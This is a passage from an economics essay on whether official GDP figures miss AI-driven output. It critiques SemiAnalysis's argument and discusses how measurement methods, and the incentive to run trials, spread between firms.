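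The argument is strongest for services that households buy, but SemiAnalysis overstates it for services that businesses buy from one another. In its example, a firm stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of tokens, and GDP falls by $9,990. But GDP counts only final sales, and a service that a firm uses to make something else isn't a final sale. If the firm's customers pay as much as before, its profit rises by $9,990 and GDP doesn't change. Measured productivity would rise because the work takes fewer hours.

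Hidden output distorts measured growth only if its share of the economy is changing. SemiAnalysis mentions a 2013 revision that began counting research and similar spending as investment. The revision added about $3.6 trillion to US output for the 1990s but barely changed the growth rate, because the addition was spread evenly over the decade. If hidden AI output rose from 1% to 2% of the economy in a year, official growth would be about one percentage point too low that year.

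Nobody knows how much of AI's benefit official figures miss. SemiAnalysis estimates that current AI could take over or assist with tasks that cost employers about $1.5 trillion, but says this measures exposed labour, not missing output. It also finds that AI currently helps workers more often than it replaces them, and rarely does the latter. SemiAnalysis sells its research to investors who would like to hear that the benefits are larger than they look. Its account is a good reason to doubt that official figures capture everything, but it isn't evidence that they miss a large amount.

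Better records inside firms could improve measures of output. If accounting firms counted the returns they prepared and the errors they later corrected, statisticians could track the price of a correct tax return, and the 20% fall in fees would appear as higher output per worker.

### When the method spreads

The economy gains most if measurement methods spread beyond a few firms, and they spread easily. Employees of Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft have published papers on how to run and interpret experiments, and companies such as Ramp sell their tracking software to anyone. Software sold to every firm in an industry can't give each an edge over the others, but it could help them all waste less.

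As a method spreads, the first firm's advantage shrinks, which may be why the American factories that used data in their decisions gained less from it over time. McKinsey similarly expects early users of AI to have wider margins only until others adopt it. The hopeful view therefore makes two conflicting predictions, because the longer the best firms keep their lead, the more slowly other firms improve.

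One firm's findings spread to others less reliably than its methods do. Few advertisers followed eBay's example after its experiment became public, and eBay's result would have been wrong for some of them. A finding that AI helps new accountants but slows experienced ones may not hold at a firm with different software or clients.

Easy copying also gives firms less reason to measure. Suppose a trial costs $500,000 and reveals a use of AI that would save each of ten firms $200,000 a year. If the other nine firms copy it after a year and competition then forces all ten to pass the savings on to clients, the firm that ran the trial keeps only $200,000 in savings and ends up $300,000 worse off. It would do better not to run the trial, even though clients would then miss out on savings of $2 million a year.

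Secrecy would restore the incentive but keep the other nine firms from improving. Sharing the cost would preserve the incentive and let all ten firms improve. A trade association, a university or a government could run one trial across all ten and publish the result, as researchers already do for start-ups and small businesses. If each firm paid $50,000, it would recover its money in three months, long before competition eroded the savings.
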